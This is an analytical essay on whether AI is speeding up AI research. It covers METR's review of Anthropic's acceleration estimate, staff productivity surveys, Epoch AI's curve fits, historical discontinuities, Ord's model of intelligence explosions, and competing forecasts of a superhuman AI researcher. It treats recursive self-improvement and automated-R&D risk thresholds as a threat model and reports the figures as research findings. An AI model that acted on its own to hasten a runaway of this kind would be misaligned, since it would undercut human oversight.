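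AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

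When METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This wider range is more realistic than the confidence interval, which depends on METR having chosen the right analysis.

METR also had more recent models, including three unreleased ones whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

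Results from the internal models make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that it did.

The result also surprised people who knew the field well. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR was doubtful because research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace.

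### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress. Suppose a company's training compute triples every year, and each tripling adds 10 points to an index. Compute then helps explain why the index rises. But for compute to make the index rise faster than before, it would have to more than triple each year.

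The remaining possible causes are better algorithms, better data, more or better staff, and help from AI. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which human advances came first. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up that seemed to come from reasoning models rather than from AI's help with research.

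METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If AI supplied 80% of the extra growth, AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Dividing the ratio on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same answer (1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This figure covers only what AI has added since the earlier period, when models were already giving some help.

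A factor of 1.7 is below the doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy, but the estimate is too uncertain to say with confidence whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

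METR said it might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and automating more research tasks could raise them again. The AECI had also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR might equally have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR might also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would inflate any ratio that uses those years as a baseline. For example, if an index used to grow by 15 points a year and now grows by 30, the ratio is 2. If 20 points would have been normal for the earlier period, the ratio should be 1.5.

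This last worry is more serious because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

### What the public can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

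METR's two main numbers are the slope ratio and the figure of 80%, and because of the redactions, the second has much less public support. Anthropic has published the method behind the slope ratio, and METR reported how far the result moved under other assumptions. The 80% figure rests on METR's reading of evidence that almost nobody else has seen. Even people with access to that evidence disagreed, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine.

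METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, received during or before the project, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures are reassuring, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has some reason to soften its criticism, and METR noted that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

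Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, though withholding the causes also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it measured up against its policy.

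### Do the staff really work faster?

In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the company's best internal model estimated a factor of about 12, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The company's staff had answered informally on Slack, with little effort. The question is also hard to answer properly, because an engineer would have to imagine doing the same work without a tool they now use all day, and leave out work they would never have attempted without it.

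Anthropic's earlier surveys had problems too. The conclusion of its February report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. In the original report, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A 2025 METR experiment is the best reason to distrust programmers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

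That result applies to tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's models. METR (2026) has since updated it, and newer models probably do speed developers up. But the method has become unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and they tend to hold back the tasks where they would miss it most. The trial then measures AI on the remaining tasks, where it helps least. The 2025 finding still shows that skilled people can misjudge both the size of the effect and its direction.

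Counting code avoids relying on impressions, which can be faulty. In Anthropic's records, code output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. It started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level.

Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other half of the work would remain.

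Researchers can also change what they do when code becomes easier to produce, for example by writing tools they would previously have gone without. Kwa (2026), of METR, accounted for such effects using several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model writes much of it, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The argument is still useful because it starts from a recorded quantity instead of a guess.

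### Why doubled productivity need not double progress

A researcher who is twice as productive may not make twice as much progress. Many ideas in AI work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a company has to test the promising ones at scale. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 20 large experiments a month and normally has 20 good ideas to test. If AI helps it produce 40 good ideas, it can still test only 20. Choosing the most promising 20 will speed up its progress, but by much less than a factor of two.

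Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first. For both reasons, Anthropic expects that doubling its staff, or doubling what each employee can do, would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress.

Economists describe this with an elasticity, written ε:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

If ε were 1, twice the productivity would bring twice the progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that a productivity gain of about 4 times produced less than twice the progress, and that reaching 2 times would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress and the elasticity is constant, then ε is about 0.19, which gives these values:

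| Productivity multiplier | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.0 |

The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October would therefore imply about 1.6 times the progress, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. But the 12-fold figure comes from the informal polls, so this agreement is limited evidence. If staff were only two or three times as productive, AI would account for only a small part of the acceleration, given an elasticity of 0.19.

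At least one of these estimates would then have to be wrong. METR may have credited AI with too much, or the elasticity may be higher than Anthropic thought in April. The second is quite possible, because AI can find faster ways to run experiments and help researchers drop bad ideas before using much computing power on them. Both would ease the shortage of computing power that keeps the elasticity low.

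Measuring results directly would be better. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to study whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Another METR study separated human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Outsiders can check such records, which is a great advantage over interviews and private data.

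Rates of discovery can also mislead. If a new model brings 500 old problems within reach, researchers may solve most of them in a few months, and the rate will then fall even though the model is as useful as ever. A burst of mathematical proofs also needn't mean that AI research has sped up, because checking a proof doesn't require a large training run, as testing an idea in AI research often does.

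### How can agents fail at research and still speed it up?

An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a 50% success rate, the average time is 20 minutes plus half of three hours, or just under two hours, so the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher would be only about 1.2 times as fast at a 25% success rate, and about 3 times as fast at 80%.

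Suppose an agent has to complete a project of ten such tasks in a row without help. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, the agent will complete the project about once in 1,000 attempts. The same agent makes a person 1.6 times as fast, but it is almost useless on its own because nobody catches its first mistake. Real agents can notice some of their own errors and try again, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. But this contrast explains how assistance can speed up a laboratory even if fully automated research still fails.

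Anthropic reports that in an outside test, an early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. Judging by people's results on a simpler version, an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement those four. But Mythos Preview did not complete the task. It judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, though it also had little time for experiments.

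One task is little evidence. This one suited an AI unusually well because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback, although the time limit put the AI at a disadvantage. Either way, a researcher working with the model could have kept its four insights and thrown out its weaker ideas.

Anthropic's own staff had to supervise the model in a similar way. When Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial, a user asked it twice to check its facts and still found errors. The model could reach the right answer once the user questioned a claim, but it had not checked the claim before writing it. In programming, METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified problems. Such work can still save time for the person who reviews it.

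METR found much the same division at Anthropic, where staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. Ordinary gains in reliability could make autonomous research seem to arrive suddenly. If the success rate in the ten-task example rose from 50% to 95%, a researcher would get through such tasks about six times as fast as without the agent, and the agent would finish 60% of the projects alone.

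## What should one jump change in a forecast?

A jump might bring the next milestone forward by a few months or every later milestone forward by years, depending on how fast progress is afterwards. The jump could be a one-off gain, after which progress continues at its old pace from a higher starting point. Progress could also stay faster than before, or keep speeding up.

Suppose a company's capability index has grown by one point a month. The trend predicts 100 for the next model, but the model scores 106, which puts it six months ahead of the trend. In the table, the lasting-change case doubles the pace to two points a month. The rising-pace case also starts at two points a month, but the pace then doubles every six months.

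| What happens next | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Months needed to reach 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 109 | 118 | 130 | 24 |
| Lasting change of pace | 112 | 130 | 154 | 12 |
| Rising pace | 112 | 142 | 286 | 9 |

On the old trend, the index would have taken 30 months to reach 130. A one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by six months. A lasting change brings 130 forward by 18 months and 160 by 33, so it affects distant forecasts most.

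After three months, though, the rows differ by only three points, which can be less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. For example, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9 on its index, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of which pattern fits recent progress best. It used four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
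- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so steady doubling gives a straight line.
- An index built from several mathematics tests.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools.

The group fitted eight curves to each measure. A straight line represents a constant pace. Two others allow a sudden change. One is a line with at most one bend, and the other fits separate lines to reasoning models and to the rest. The remaining five can keep accelerating. They range from a line with a slight logarithmic upward curve, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

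A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early scores, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The best description of this period is therefore a jump combined with a lasting increase in pace.

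WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

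Epoch AI could not settle on one curve. It removed single data points, or blocks covering a tenth of the data, and checked whether another curve then predicted better than the one that had originally predicted best. Several accelerating curves did so often enough to remain plausible. In an invented example, one curve starts at zero and grows by 10 points a year for two years, then by 20 points a year. Another is the quadratic 7*t* + 2*t*², where *t* is the time in years. The two stay within 2 points of each other for the first four years, so removing a few data points could change which one predicts better.

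| Year | Line with a bend | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 4.5 | 70 | 72 |
| 8 | 140 | 184 |

With four years of data and errors of a few points, nobody could tell these curves apart, and testing their six-month forecasts would barely help. But the curves differ widely by year 8, so a good fit to recent scores is weak evidence for a distant forecast.

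The study also bears on whether AI caused later accelerations. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's recent acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Reasoning models are a counterexample, because they came from a change in how people trained and ran models, and the faster trend continued long after the first of them appeared. A lasting acceleration therefore doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

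### How common were large jumps in the past?

Other technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, uses historical data on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measures each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

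Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump of at least a century that also broke clearly with the earlier trend. These larger, clearer jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average, and a typical trend had about one per thousand years. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had a jump of ten years or more.

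AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to an average. A comment in a discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities* compares the survey's results with a list of suspected jumps. The survey had covered seven of the suspected big jumps and confirmed three.

The counts also depend on which curve the researchers expected. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

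These base rates don't apply directly to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. That puts it four months ahead of trend, while the survey's smallest category starts at ten years. The survey is more relevant to claims that AI will leap decades ahead of its trend. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, but it considers the question open.

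Still, a large jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and the yearly gain then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. This was only a quick observation, and many jumps were not followed by such a change, but it is a reason to give some weight to the possibility of a lasting change of pace after a large jump.

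### What a runaway would need

For AI progress to run away, each round of improvement must add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the usual model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*ʳ

Here *A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, and less time if *r* is above 1. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 0.8, the next two take about 13.8 and 15.8 months. If *r* is 1.2, they take about 10.4 and 9.1 months, and *A* becomes infinite in the model after just under eight years.

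In one version, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, so twice the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then

*r* = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, λ is 1, but duplicated work can make it smaller. With a fixed supply of computers, *r* is above 1 only if λ is larger than β. Burtsev's reproduction number weighs similar forces as a ratio.

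Ord points out that this model treats improvement as continuous, although a company has to design, train and test each new system. He calls the time needed for each cycle the "generation time". If generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of improvements can happen before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, however much each improvement adds.

A runaway to infinity would need generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite total. For example, 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on add up to 24 months. Ord considers such a runaway very unlikely. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

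Progress can be fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, while the rest take one month each. After less than two years, capability would be doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks a period of acceleration might end in this kind of fast exponential growth, which would later level off as it approached other limits.

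A few years of data can't show which path AI is on. If the monthly growth rate went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in steps of 10 points, capability would never reach infinity at a finite date, even though the early figures would look like a runaway. The choice of measure can mislead too. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never fails at the kinds of task in METR's test. The model could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

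### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself. He tentatively estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He still expects very rapid progress, but not a sudden explosion.

Part of Naam's case is that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could complete the company's own research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Benchmark trends suggested about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. In November, he added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

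The other part concerns diminishing returns. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments scales as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. This measure is crude, because the experiments may also have improved, and a shortage of computing power may have limited their number.

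The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reached a very different conclusion in November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

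Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given such a large effect by November a chance of less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the new evidence forwards:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
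| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

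The dates are close together, but they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and some depend on staff estimates that METR considered very weak. The February date also moves later if the model is required to match a smaller effect of 1.2 times in May.

The group's forecasts have also changed direction within a year. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and the August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed.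 Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but swings this large suggest that the next one could be large too. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The deepest disagreement is over how much extra AI researchers contribute, which is λ in Ord's formula. Naam notes that in an explosion model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. Naam thinks experiments with large teams of agents point to much smaller gains on hard problems.

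Suppose β is 0.5. Then *r* is 1.9 with Chan's assumption and 1.5 with Eth and Davidson's, so progress accelerates. If λ is only 0.1, *r* is 0.6 and the feedback fades. The value of β is also in dispute. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

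The date of the first superhuman AI researcher depends less on λ, because several of the AI Futures Project's projections assume only that recent trends continue, with no further speed-up from automation. What happens after that date depends heavily on λ. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is about 1.9 times as fast weakens Naam's September claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't settle whether the feedback can sustain itself.

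### How far to move

After one surprising model, a forecaster should bring dates forward by roughly the size of the jump, minus an allowance for error, and give some weight to the possibility that progress has sped up. The next model is then almost as important to the forecast as the surprising one.

To see this, return to the model that scored 106 instead of 100. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the extra six points were an error in the score, and divides the rest among the three patterns. Six months later, another model arrives. The four explanations predict scores of 106, 112, 118 and 118, in the order of the table. If the errors in the new score are normal with a standard deviation of three points, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

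| Explanation | After the first jump | If the next model scores 117 | If it scores 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the score | 25% | 0% | 6% |
| One-off gain | 45% | 28% | 86% |
| Lasting change of pace | 20% | 48% | 5% |
| Rising pace | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| Average months from the jump to a score of 130 | 22 | 15 | 23 |

The first jump cuts the average wait from 30 months to 22. A second high score cuts it to 15, while a score of 112 leaves it close to where it was. The starting percentages are invented, and a forecaster who gave more weight to a faster pace would change the forecast more after the first jump. A second high score can't distinguish a lasting change from a rising pace here, because both would give a score of 118 after six months.

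Todd took a similar approach to Mythos Preview. He thought the jump was most likely either a fluke, which could include Anthropic just catching up, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. As a test, he predicted that if Anthropic's index was a good guide, the model would complete tasks of about six hours 80% of the time. METR later estimated that length at three hours, according to Naam. A small change to forecasts was therefore reasonable in the spring, and results from several later models justified a larger one by November.

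Some observations would justify moving further still:

- The next two or three models stay above the old trend, at other companies as well as Anthropic and on public indexes as well as private ones. This would support a lasting change of pace across the field.
- The pace rises again while generation times fall. This would support a rising pace, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.
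- AI completes much longer pieces of real research without help. This would answer Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do.
- Progress speeds up without a matching rise in spending on computing power. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some critics of METR's study think faster-growing spending explains Anthropic's gains, although METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration.

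Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it still needs careful interpretation. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had long been growing faster than OpenAI. Combined growth can accelerate this way even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.
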